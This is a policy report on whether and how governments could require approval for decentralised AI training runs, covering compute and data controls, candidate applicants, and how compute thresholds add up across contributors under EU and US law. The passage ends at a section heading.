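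Compute use is also hard to measure when training is decentralised. A regulator can count chips and look up their speed to work out the hardware's capacity, but legal thresholds count the operations a developer has used. For a big cluster built to train models, the regulator can estimate use from capacity and how long the cluster has been running. Capacity is a much poorer guide to use for a gaming card, which may spend most evenings running games. Each machine can still count its own work accurately, but somebody has to collect the counts to get the total.

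The concentrated supply chain is the feature that decentralised training weakens least, because a scattered run depends on the same few companies as a centralised one. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making the most advanced chips to other companies' designs, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. But controlling production gives no control over chips that have already left the factory. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already in circulation. He thinks widespread dispersal of hardware might be effectively irreversible.

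Sastry and colleagues also recommend exempting consumer hardware and small-scale compute from any controls, mainly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. In 2024 this exemption barely weakened enforcement, because only large companies could have paid for a run of 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of renting enough chips at $100 million or more, and the chip speed and hourly price they assume actually give about $520 million. An open-network run, however, combines the small-scale compute that the exemption covers. Extending the controls to gaming cards would cause the intrusion that the exemption was meant to prevent. A regulator who wants to reach open-network runs will probably have to regulate something other than the chips, such as the organisers or the payments.

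### Many sites, few owners

Most of this matters only if frontier training spreads to many *owners*, and there is a good argument that it won't. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two of Sastry's co-authors, point out that a company can train across more sites without increasing the number of companies involved. (The article uses "decentralized" for what this report calls distributed training.) They estimate that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even when each company's sites are combined. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up.

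The argument also applies to rented chips. Cloud companies collect data on how much their customers use, so they know who is renting on a large scale. If the government ran a scheme for sharing this data, a developer who split a run between several clouds would show up in the combined records. Building a secret network of smaller data centres also looks unpromising, because each would still be conspicuous and laying fibre-optic cable between them would require large construction projects.

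The ownership figures support Heim and Pilz. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The technology for scattered training improved over the same period. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Kryś and colleagues add that very fast memory makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, which makes them too expensive for most people.

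The companies that train AI models don't always own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute, according to Epoch AI, and joint ventures own some data centres. Even with a complete list of chip owners, a regulator would rely on a few cloud companies to report what their customers were doing. Those companies earn money from these customers, so the law would need to require them to report rather than leave it to goodwill.

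A high share can also leave many chips in other hands. Epoch AI estimated that the total at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 15.7 million H100 chips. If the five giants held 71%, other owners had the equivalent of about 4.5 million. On Sastry's assumptions, a run that reached 10^26 operations in 100 days needs about 39,000 H100s, less than 1% of that remainder. Barnett argues that enough untracked chips could defeat a restriction even if most chips stayed easy to track.

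This weakens Heim and Pilz's argument less than it seems to, because much of the remainder belongs to other identifiable companies, including Chinese firms and smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave, which had 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Most of those chips are presumably in use, and a decentralised run would waste some of the computing power it could get. But Epoch AI counts dozens of smaller cloud providers, along with businesses and research laboratories that own chips, and its main figures leave out chips smuggled into China. A list of a dozen companies would cover the frontier but not everyone who could cross a legal threshold. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises a similar concern that, although leading companies like OpenAI probably wouldn't hide the scale of their training, some other actor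 might.

The cable part of the argument has already weakened, because Google DeepMind's training run across four regions of the United States needed only the kind of links that data centres already have. The Transformer article identifies reinforcement learning as the development most likely to undermine the argument, because it may need neither huge facilities nor new fibre. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher quoted in the article, cautioned that all of this was highly uncertain.

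Falling compute requirements are a more serious threat. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls between threefold and 60-fold a year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. Barnett considers this kind of progress almost impossible to reverse, but advances in distributed training only difficult to reverse.

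Sastry and colleagues answer that the frontier moves as well. If more compute keeps producing better models, the best ones will always need more than most people can afford, and only a few companies will make them. That seems right, but it helps only a rule aimed at the best current models. If the worry is instead a fixed level of danger, such as a model that can walk a novice through making a pathogen, the list of parties able to reach it gets longer every year and eventually includes groups of the size that now train over the internet. The case for watching a dozen owners therefore depends on what the approval rule is for.

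### Data

Data seems less suited to regulation than compute. Sastry and colleagues rate it low for detectability and concentration of supply. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) examine whether governments could still regulate data to control what frontier models can do, not just to protect privacy or copyright, and they acknowledge the obstacles.

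A chip that is busy with one run can't work on another, so a regulator who controls chips can ration them. Training doesn't use up data, so a hospital could use the same records in five runs at once. Data is also easy to copy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies trained weights as "excludable until leaked", and the same is true of a private dataset. Nobody can recall text that is already public, but records that have never left one organisation's computers are fairly easy to control. The data most likely to attract new partners to a decentralised run is therefore also data that someone can still refuse to let others use.

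A developer who can't get data may be able to generate it with a model. Hausenloy and colleagues list the growth of this synthetic data among the difficulties, and Thakur and Hausenloy, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, think it could undermine rules based on compute as well as those based on data. For example, it could weaken compute rules by moving part of the computing from the training run to the model that wrote the examples, which may belong to somebody else.

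Hausenloy and colleagues propose measures for each party that handles data. Producers could plant canary tokens, distinctive strings that a model would know only if it had trained on the material. Collectors could filter out malicious content, developers could report what data they use and guard it better, and sellers could check who their customers are. Filtering and reporting work in a decentralised run if one team chooses the data, as Covenant AI and Pluralis did, but they work badly if hospitals train on records that nobody else may see. Canary tokens are the most promising of these measures for an open network, because a checker can test the finished model without any contributor's cooperation. But they provide evidence only after training, which is late for a rule that requires permission to train.

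Private data can now shape a model without a joint training run. With the method in *FlexOlmo* (2025), each owner trains its own module on its own machines at any time. The modules then form one model, in which a component called a router selects the modules used for each input. Because the owners don't need to synchronise, there is no regular traffic to detect. An owner can also leave by removing its module, which is impossible in ordinary training because everyone's changes are mixed in the same weights.

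Letting data owners add and withdraw modules benefits them but makes an approval rule harder to apply. If five owners supply modules and each can come or go, there are 2^5 = 32 possible combinations, all with somewhat different abilities. A regulator who approved the full set would not have tested the other 31. Ordinary synchronised training still produces a single product to regulate, but with separate modules it becomes less clear what that product is. Withdrawing a module also has less effect if somebody has kept a copy.

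The privacy isn't complete either. To set up the router, each FlexOlmo owner shares the average of the embeddings of its N private documents, an embedding being a list of numbers that summarises a text. *MetaMoE* (2026) describes a more cautious method, in which the owner mixes this average, μ_priv, with the average of m public documents, μ_proxy, and shares only the result:

e = [N / (N + m)] × μ_priv + [m / (N + m)] × μ_proxy

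An outsider can calculate μ_proxy, but cannot recover μ_priv without knowing N, the number of private documents. Anyone who knows both N and m can rearrange the equation to get μ_priv. N is one of the first things a regulator would ask for to find out how much each party had contributed. Contributors could report N in confidence, but a public register of dataset sizes would remove the protection.

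The most developed follow-up to this work concerns biology. More than 100 researchers have backed controls on certain biological data, which Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) set out in *Science*. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) compares the proposed controls to those on sensitive health records and notes that most biological data would stay open. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter handling for data more likely to give a model dangerous abilities.

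Controls on access to data don't depend on where the chips are. A laboratory that measures how mutations change a virus knows it has the data, can store it securely, and can refuse to share it whether the applicant plans to train in one data centre or on the computers of 300 volunteers. Approval would then apply to access to the data instead of to the training run. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues more broadly for the same shift, because small models trained on excellent data can match larger ones and rules based only on model size miss them.

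A serious objection, however, comes from the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which concludes that nobody can identify in advance the particular data points whose removal would stop a model from making dangerous predictions but preserve the useful ones, and that the main alternative is to leave out large swaths of data. If so, a capable model may work around a narrow restricted band, while a wide one hinders legitimate research. The five levels restrict whole categories rather than individual points, so the objection doesn't defeat them, but it does make calling them "narrow" look optimistic. The levels also do nothing about dangers that come from ordinary text and code, such as hacking skill.

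### The four cases compared

Although chips and data are very different, a regulator has to find out much the same things about both. The table covers seven of these things for each of the four cases.

| Feature | One firm, many sites | Consortium | Open network | Run split to avoid the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful contribution | A data centre | A university cluster or one hospital's records | One gaming card, if the network divides the model | Thousands of rented chips |
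| Holders of the inputs | One firm, perhaps with a few cloud companies | About ten, all named in a contract | Dozens to hundreds, many known only by an account or internet address | A few cloud companies, each aware of its own customer |
| Coordinator | The firm | The foundation | Usually a startup; in principle nobody | The developer, who stays hidden |
| Tracing inputs to a person | Easy | Easy for chips, hard for private records | Easy to an account, hard to a person | Easy for each part, hard for the whole |
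| Measuring the total | The firm knows it | The foundation can add it up | Outsiders can estimate it if the project publishes enough | Only the developer knows it |
| Withdrawing a contribution | The firm can stop everything | Members can leave, but what the model learned from them stays | Anyone can leave, and the run continues | One cloud company can stop its own part |
| Jurisdictions | Usually one | Four | Unknown, possibly dozens | As many as the developer chooses |

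The size of the smallest useful contribution largely determines how many parties there can be. Pluralis-8B could admit people with one gaming card, but Covenant-72B's hardware requirements excluded them. At the other extreme, the split run divides 1.2 × 10^26 operations between four clouds over 100 days. Each cloud company would have a customer using nearly 12,000 H100s and would know who that customer was, though it might not know what the customer was doing. The developer could use 40 providers, but it would then need 40 accounts and 40 sets of records, and the extra copies would reduce quality somewhat.

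Outsiders can know more about an open network's training than about a company's, so the entries on measurement may look reversed. Covenant AI published enough about its model for anyone to estimate the number of operations used, while leading companies often keep such figures secret. But an open project could also withhold or falsify its figures, and even an accurate total would not show how much each contributor had supplied.

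A regulator that refused permission halfway through a run would be asking contributors to withdraw. A contributor who leaves takes away only future computing. The model keeps what it has learned, and the remaining machines carry on, as Pluralis-8B's did. Ordering individual contributors to stop would therefore achieve little unless a great many obeyed at once. The hospitals in the consortium could take away more than future computing only if they used something like FlexOlmo, which lets them take their module with them.

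Lenient countries might attract laboratories away from strict ones, as Carpenter and Ezell warn. With medicines, Europe instead moved towards stricter American practice, but it would be risky to count on the same thing happening with AI. A drug company that wants to sell in the United States has to satisfy the FDA wherever it did its research, whereas people can download an open model across a border without its makers selling anything there. The consortium is easier to regulate, since its members have addresses and reputations in all four countries, but one regulator could refuse permission while the other three allowed the run to continue.

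Whether a run has a coordinator affects almost every other row. A coordinator can tell the regulator how many tokens the model has seen, hold the complete weights for testing and often switch the run off. If nobody does these jobs, no one can answer the regulator's questions, even if every contributor is honest. Kryś and colleagues say that people in decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution. It is mostly a future problem, because Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B each had a company making decisions throughout. Under an approval rule written today, the regulator would have someone to contact in all four cases, although the developer of the split run would be trying to avoid detection.

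## Who would have to apply for approval?

Approval only makes sense for a party that can act on it, although a regulator can write to almost anyone connected with a training run. An applicant must be able to supply the evidence, which for a finished model requires access to the complete weights. It must also be able to keep the conditions of approval, such as pausing the run after a bad test result, and have something to lose if it breaks them. A company training on its own chips meets all these requirements. When the chips and data have many owners, different parties may meet different requirements, and there may be nobody who can stop the run.

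### How drug law picks one applicant

Drug trials have the same problem on a smaller scale, because one trial may take place at dozens of hospitals. A single sponsor applies to the FDA, rather than each hospital. The federal definition reproduced by FindLaw describes a sponsor as a person who "takes responsibility for and initiates a clinical investigation". A sponsor can be a company, a university, a government agency or an individual. The investigator is the person who gives the drug to patients or directs those who do.

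The FDA's *General responsibilities of sponsors* requires a trial's sponsor to choose qualified investigators, give them the information they need and make sure someone monitors the trial. The sponsor must also ensure that every site follows the plan in the application, and promptly tell the FDA and all the investigators about significant new risks. If a doctor at one hospital ignores the plan, the FDA can therefore raise it with the sponsor. The sponsor can hand any or all of its duties to a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials for others.

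A drug's sponsor is the firm that prepares and submits the dossier, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, and need not have invented the drug. Paying for a trial doesn't make an organisation the sponsor either, according to the University of Arizona's *Sponsor-Investigator Requirements* (2020). If AI law followed the same logic, Google's researchers would not have to apply on behalf of everyone who used DiLoCo, and a cloud company would not become an applicant just by renting out chips.

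The consortium fits this model well. Its foundation starts the run, picks the universities and hospitals, and can write the rules they must follow. An open network fits much less well, because a sponsor chooses its investigators, whereas Covenant AI let anyone with the hardware register. Its validator did monitor contributors, but it checked whether their updates improved the model, not whether the contributors followed a safety plan.

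Drug companies also have a strong reason to apply, since they can't sell a drug without approval. People who intend to give a model away have much less to gain from approval, so an AI rule couldn't rely on anyone volunteering and would have to specify who must apply.

### The European answer for consortia

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. A provider is a person or organisation that builds or commissions a model and then releases it commercially under its own name or brand, even if users pay nothing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count company A as the provider if it pays company B to build a model and then releases it, or if it uploads its own model to a website that company C runs.

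The guidelines also cover a consortium that has a model developed for it by different people or organisations and then places it on the market. The provider is usually the coordinator but might be the consortium itself, depending on the case. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary from artificialintelligenceact.eu, presents the two possibilities as roughly equal and adds that the choice depends on "the facts and contractual arrangements". The Commission's text treats the coordinator as the usual provider and doesn't mention contracts. The difference could matter, because members who could choose the provider by contract would be tempted to pick whichever of them had the least money.

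The Commission does not define "coordinator", and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on its guidelines, and its enforcement powers, including fines, took effect on 2 August 2026.

All of this depends on the model reaching the market, meaning that someone supplies it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Offering a free download can count, and so can putting the model in a chatbot. Purely internal use counts if it is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights in the EU. If a consortium trained a model but never supplied or used it, the model would have no provider, and the consortium's coordinator would have no obligations under these rules. The EU rules establish who is responsible for a product, which is only part of what a rule on training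 needs.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission expects it to estimate the compute before the main pre-training run begins. Someone therefore has to act as the provider months before there is a model to sell. This is harder for five universities that haven't yet agreed who will publish the model than for a company that already plans a release, and the guidelines don't specify which university should send the notice. The universities only have to notify the Commission, and can start training without waiting for a reply.

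Covenant-72B is an example of how the rule might apply when strangers train a model together. Its training took an estimated 4.8 × 10^23 operations, above the 10^23 at which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. Covenant AI designed the model, chose the data and put its name on the result. If it supplied the model in the EU as part of its business, then it, rather than any of the 70 or more contributors, is probably the provider. At that size the provider's duties are fairly light: a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data and, unless the model qualifies as open source, technical documentation.

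The guidelines also cover developers based outside the EU. If a foreign network gives its model to a company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product sold in the EU, the network's developer is the provider unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU. If it has, the company selling the product becomes the provider. This makes someone responsible for a commercial product, but it doesn't help with a model that people download and run at home.

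### Rules for developers and rules for suppliers

American state laws apply earlier. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or "initiated the training" of one, using or intending to use more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording. A foundation that started a consortium run of that size would be covered from the first day, even if it never published anything. A founder who launched an open-network run of that size and then left would also be covered, despite no longer being able to stop it.

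These definitions would be a better starting point for an approval rule than the EU's, but most of the duties attached to them would not apply to the consortium. Only *large* frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including that of their affiliates, must publish a safety framework. An affiliate must control the developer, be controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Ten members with equal votes would probably not control the foundation, so the regulator couldn't count their revenue. Two cloud companies worth billions could supply the chips while the foundation, with its small budget, stayed below the threshold. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but in New York it would not have to file the disclosure statement required of large developers.

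The two states also differ on who can be a "person". The amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, includes a "group of persons acting in concert", while SB 53 has no definition of its own. New York's wording should help against a developer who splits a run between several shell companies, since the state could treat them as one person. It might also cover the volunteers in an open network, although it's unclear whether people who joined months apart acted in concert. Even if they did, a group with no officers or bank account can't fill in a form or promise to follow conditions.

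CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have put duties on the companies supplying the compute. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. SB 1047 wouldn't have required permission to train, but a rule that did could usefully split duties between developers and compute suppliers in the same way.

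Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down before training began. The operator of a large computing cluster had duties whenever a customer used enough compute to train a covered model. It had to:

- record who the customer was, how they were paying and what they wanted the compute for;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
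- keep the internet addresses the customer used;
- be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly.

It also had to keep records of all this for seven years and show them to the state's Attorney General on request.

These checks look well suited to catching a developer who splits a run between four clouds, but a developer could have avoided them by renting from clouds with smaller clusters. Under the bill's definition, a cluster had to have a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at their full advertised speed. Its machines had to be connected by data-centre networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Sites connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, as in Google DeepMind's four-region run, would have counted separately, and a Covenant-72B contributor's eight-chip server was thousands of times too small.

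Even at a big enough cluster, the duty applied only to a customer using resources "sufficient to train a covered model", and the bill didn't say how long the training could take. The nearly 12,000 H100s that the split run rents from each cloud could perform 10^26 operations in about 100 days at full advertised speed, but would need about 11 months at 30% of that speed, which is what Sastry and colleagues assume. Cloud companies could reasonably disagree about whether this was sufficient. A better version of the duty would probably depend on what each customer rents across all its suppliers, regardless of the size of any one cluster.

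CSIS describes the shutdown duty as one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all omit it. That is a problem for any approval rule built on them, because a regulator can't enforce a requirement to stop training if nobody is able to stop it.

### Five possible applicants

The table compares five candidates across the four cases.

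| Candidate | One firm, many sites | Consortium | Open network | Run split to avoid the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The firm, which can do everything required | The foundation, if its contract gives it enough power | A startup, if there is one | The developer, who has no intention of applying |
| Author of the network's software | Often the same firm | Has no power over the members | Useful only if it can still change or stop the network | May not know that the run exists |
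| Contributors above a minimum size | The firm | The cloud companies and universities, but perhaps not the hospitals | Few or none, unless the minimum is very low | The same developer under several names |
| Cloud provider | Can confirm what the firm rented | Can confirm its own share | Sees only rented machines | Has the best chance of noticing |
| Publisher of the finished weights | The firm, if it releases the model | The foundation or a member | Anyone with a complete copy | The developer, if it releases the model |

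The coordinator is the best applicant wherever one exists, since it usually has both the information and the weights that a regulator would want. In a consortium, though, the members would need to give the coordinating foundation enforceable powers by contract. If it could not make a university disconnect its chips, it could not honestly accept a condition requiring it to pause the run.

Requiring the *software's author* to apply would be simple, since open-network software usually has a known author, but it would discourage people from publishing ordinary research code. Programmers publish training tools without knowing who will use them, and they would have to answer for every run. The Commission similarly doesn't treat a website that hosts models as the provider of everything others upload. However, an author who keeps some power over the live network, such as the ability to change its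 rules or cut off payments, is a coordinator in practice, and the rule should treat them as one. Sam Dare's unconfirmed accusations against Bittensor's co-founder describe power of this kind.

If the larger contributors shared the job of applying, who had to apply would depend heavily on where the minimum contribution was set. In Covenant-72B, an average of 16.9 updates counted in each round, so a contributor who took part throughout would have supplied about 6% of the total. A 10% minimum would have covered nobody, while a 1% minimum might have covered dozens of contributors, none of whom chose the data or designed the model. In Pluralis-8B, Pluralis supplied about 30% of the computing power, and a 10% minimum would probably have covered only Pluralis, which was the coordinator anyway. Contributors could also stay under a minimum by registering several accounts. A minimum based on compute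 would miss a hospital that used a few chips to train the model on a million patient records.

Large contributors could still be required not to join a run that needs approval and hasn't got it. Complying with this rule would be much easier than applying for approval. A Pluralis-8B contributor who held one of the model's seven stages could not have tested the model for a regulator, but could have checked whether the run was on an approved list.

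Cloud companies are in a similar position. They know who pays for the chips and can switch them off, but customers don't have to tell them what a model is for and often won't want to. They are therefore better suited to enforcing the approval rules than to applying for approval. Applying on their customers' behalf would also require them to examine private data and code, which hospitals in particular would resist.

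The publisher is easy to find when a company releases a model under its own name. But an approval rule for publishers would apply only after training, so it could control the model's release but not the training run. It also works badly when many people hold the weights. Every Covenant-72B contributor, for example, had a complete copy and could have uploaded it from an anonymous account. A developer who split a run to avoid the rules might also use the model privately and never publish it.

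### The case with no applicant

Of these arrangements, only the open network without a coordinator has nobody who could do the applicant's job. *SoK* (2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI, describes three roles in such a network. Miners train the model. Validators check the miners' updates and record the accepted ones on the blockchain. Delegators put money behind miners or validators they trust in return for a share of the rewards. A miner knows about its own machine, a validator knows about the updates it has scored, and a delegator may know nothing about the model. The regulator could order any one of them to apply, but that party could not describe the whole run or promise to stop it.

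Nobody has yet built a leaderless run, but some of the startups that Kryś and colleagues describe are aiming for one. The rule should allow for that possibility without being designed entirely around it.

A run split to avoid the rules poses a different problem, because it is clear that the developer should apply, but the developer keeps quiet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a model from the research organisation RAND in which the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory be hidden by splitting its roughly 5.8 × 10^23 operations into 58 runs of 10^22. Each run could be in a different company's name, and every company would look too small to need approval. New York's "acting in concert" wording would let a court treat the 58 companies as one developer, but only after someone had found the link between them.

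### Requiring every run to name someone

A law could address uncertainty about the applicant by prohibiting anyone from starting or joining a large run that has no named responsible party. Existing law already has similar requirements. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* list a name, address and telephone number as the first item on the cover sheet of a drug sponsor's application. A model provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market, although open-source models below the highest risk category are exempt. New York's disclosure statement must include three contacts, and a developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes.

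The requirement would help most with people who want to obey the law. A university or a cloud company asked to join a run would not have to judge whether the model was dangerous or add up everyone's compute. It could check a public register for the name and refuse to join if it wasn't there. The organisers of an open network would have a reason to set up a foundation, because larger contributors would stay away without one. The regulator could also act against a nameless run without first proving who controlled it.

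A network can easily name an applicant, but that person may have no power over the training run. Suppose a volunteer signs the form for an open network of 300 machines, and the regulator then orders a pause. The volunteer posts the order in the project's chat room. Some contributors disconnect, but most don't, and training continues. The regulator can punish the volunteer but can't stop the run. A coordinator who does have control could also leave halfway through. Covenant AI left Bittensor only after it had finished training, but another company could fall out with its network sooner, so the rule would need to require a successor or a pause.

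A useful approval rule would require the responsible party to have the power to stop the run, access to the complete weights, a legal presence in the country and enough money for penalties to matter. A consortium could meet these conditions with a good contract, and Pluralis could have met the first two because it ran machines on every stage. How to divide a penalty between the responsible party and the contributors is a separate problem.

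A fully peer-to-peer network could not meet them, because it is deliberately designed so that nobody can stop it. The requirement would therefore effectively ban such training above the threshold. A legislature might reasonably want a ban, especially if it thinks the ability to stop a dangerous run matters more than the freedom to organise without a leader. It should then debate the rule as a ban, because calling it a registration requirement would hide its main effect from the people most affected.

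The requirement would do little about the split run, because its developer could present each quarter as a separate project below the threshold. None of the four projects would need a named party or an entry on the register.

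## What should trigger the requirement, and how is compute added up across parties?

If the law sets a threshold for approval, a developer can try to avoid it by presenting one training run as four small projects that each stay below it. Lawmakers have mostly defined thresholds by the number of computing operations used in training, because a developer can estimate that number before training starts, when there is no model to test. But the same run can fall above or below a compute threshold depending on which stages of training the law includes and whether it adds together the compute of separate contributors.

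### Where the lines are now

The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. When a provider notifies the European Commission, it can use benchmark scores or forecasts to argue that its model is an exception. The provider has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Planned safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission considers what the model can do before any mitigation. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

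American thresholds are mostly ten times higher. California, New York and the main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), all use 10^26. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as the successor to the Great American AI Act draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Trahan published an outline of changes on 19 November, but no new bill text had appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

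The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI expects that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026), so it wants a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the size of training runs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the limits as 10^24 operations for pre-training and 10^23 for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

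| Text | Threshold (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Basic facts about the model and incident reports, plus a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | A published safety framework and yearly outside audits, if the developer also meets revenue and spending tests | In committee |
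| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 for pre-training, 10^23 for fine-tuning | A ban, with monitoring of training between 10^22 and 10^24 | Proposal |

None of these thresholds triggers an approval rule. The treaty comes closest, but it would ban all training above its upper limit, so developers could not seek approval. The decentralised runs with known compute totals, from Pluralis-8B to Covenant-72B, all fall in the range that the treaty would monitor.

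### Which operations count

There is no agreed way to measure training compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a US law journal, estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier tests and later refinement. That convention suited models that got nearly all their ability from pre-training, but it works less well now that developers put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning.

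The Commission counts much more. Its general rule is that a provider should include all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, from the main pre-training run through anything the provider does to the model afterwards. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that the provider keeps private, even data it discards. If a provider generates 100 passages and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

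The most important rule for decentralised training is that when a developer merges or averages several sets of weights, the Commission counts the compute that produced each of them. DiLoCo and similar methods combine copies of a model in much this way, so every contributor's compute should count towards one total. The same rule seems to cover a model assembled from modules, as in FlexOlmo. If five owners each spent 3 × 10^24 operations on a module, the total would be 1.5 × 10^25. If two of them withdrew, the total for the remaining model would be 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

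Under the guidelines, a provider may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one (distillation). It may also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public material. This last exclusion could make a big difference to an open network that refines a model by reinforcement learning. In INTELLECT-2, generating attempts at problems took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights. If a network like this published its attempts as it generated them, it could argue that they were public synthetic data and that four-fifths of its reinforcement learning compute didn't count. The guidelines don't address this case, and a regulator writing an approval rule would need to.

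A different test applies to someone who modifies another developer's model. They become responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission made the test relative because the same amount of extra training takes more compute on a bigger model. Its *General FAQ* describes modifications this large as exceptional. California's vetoed SB 1047 would instead have used a fixed amount, treating a covered model as a new one after 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

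Under the EU's test, a model can pass the compute threshold without any developer having to notify the Commission. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, and an open network uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is over the threshold. But neither has to notify the Commission, because the company stayed below the threshold and the network added less than a third of the company's compute. If the company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify.

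The FRONTIER Act seems to close this gap at its own, higher threshold. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that the developer applies to an existing model. The definition doesn't require the same developer to have done the original training. On that reading, a small group that fine-tuned someone else's frontier model could become a frontier developer after very little work, which would make the definition too broad.

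The bill defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train the model, so it shouldn't matter whose machines supplied it, though the bill doesn't explicitly say that separate parties' compute adds up. The definition doesn't mention merged weights or synthetic data, so a court would have to decide how to treat both.

### Sixty contributors

Suppose 60 universities and companies train a model together, and each supplies 5 × 10^23 operations. With the chip speed and utilisation that the Commission uses in its own examples, that is about 117 H100s running for 100 days. Each contributor would supply roughly as much compute as went into the whole of Covenant-72B, but only a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Together they would supply:

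60 × (5 × 10^23) = 3 × 10^25 operations

If the law looks at each contributor, nobody is near the threshold. If it looks at the model, the run is three times over.

Now suppose that, because of drift and compression, the run is only 30% as efficient as a centralised one. A centralised run producing an equally good model would then need:

0.3 × (3 × 10^25) = 9 × 10^24 operations

That is just below the threshold. Rahman also distinguishes the operations the machines carry out from the smaller "local-equivalent" amount that a single cluster would have needed.

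The Commission counts all raw operations equally, even when they use less precise numbers. The 60 contributors' model would therefore count as 3 × 10^25 operations, and its provider would have to notify the Commission. When contesting the presumption, the provider could still argue that the run was inefficient by showing that the model performs like a smaller one.

A raw count seems better than the adjusted figure for deciding who must come forward, as long as evidence about efficiency can affect what happens next. The adjusted figure depends on a comparison with a centralised run that nobody has carried out, and the applicant would have an incentive to underestimate the efficiency. In this example the answer changes at an efficiency of one-third, so a regulator would need to tell 30% from 35%. Epoch AI's figures imply an efficiency of about 67% with eight machines and 17% with 10,000, which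 leaves plenty of room for argument about a run with 60 machines. New methods would also make any factor written into the law out of date. The adjusted figure would still be fairer in principle, because under a raw count a group of universities could face heavier duties than a company with a better model, just because their connections were slower.

Even the raw count is uncertain when a network rejects some of its contributors' work. Covenant-72B's validator used about 70% of the updates it received. At that rate, about 2.1 × 10^25 of the 60 contributors' operations would end up in the model. A rejected update resembles both discarded synthetic data, which the Commission counts because generating it was part of selecting the rest, and failed experiments, which it doesn't count.

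Someone also has to add up the compute. The Commission accepts any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, and describes two. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity in use, which would mean collecting records from all 60 contributors. The other is a rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, which requires only the model's size and the amount of text. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens comes to 3 × 10^25 operations. A coordinator would know both numbers without asking the contributors. In a run without a coordinator, an outsider could still calculate the total if the network kept a public record of the tokens processed.

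### Splitting a run to stay under the threshold

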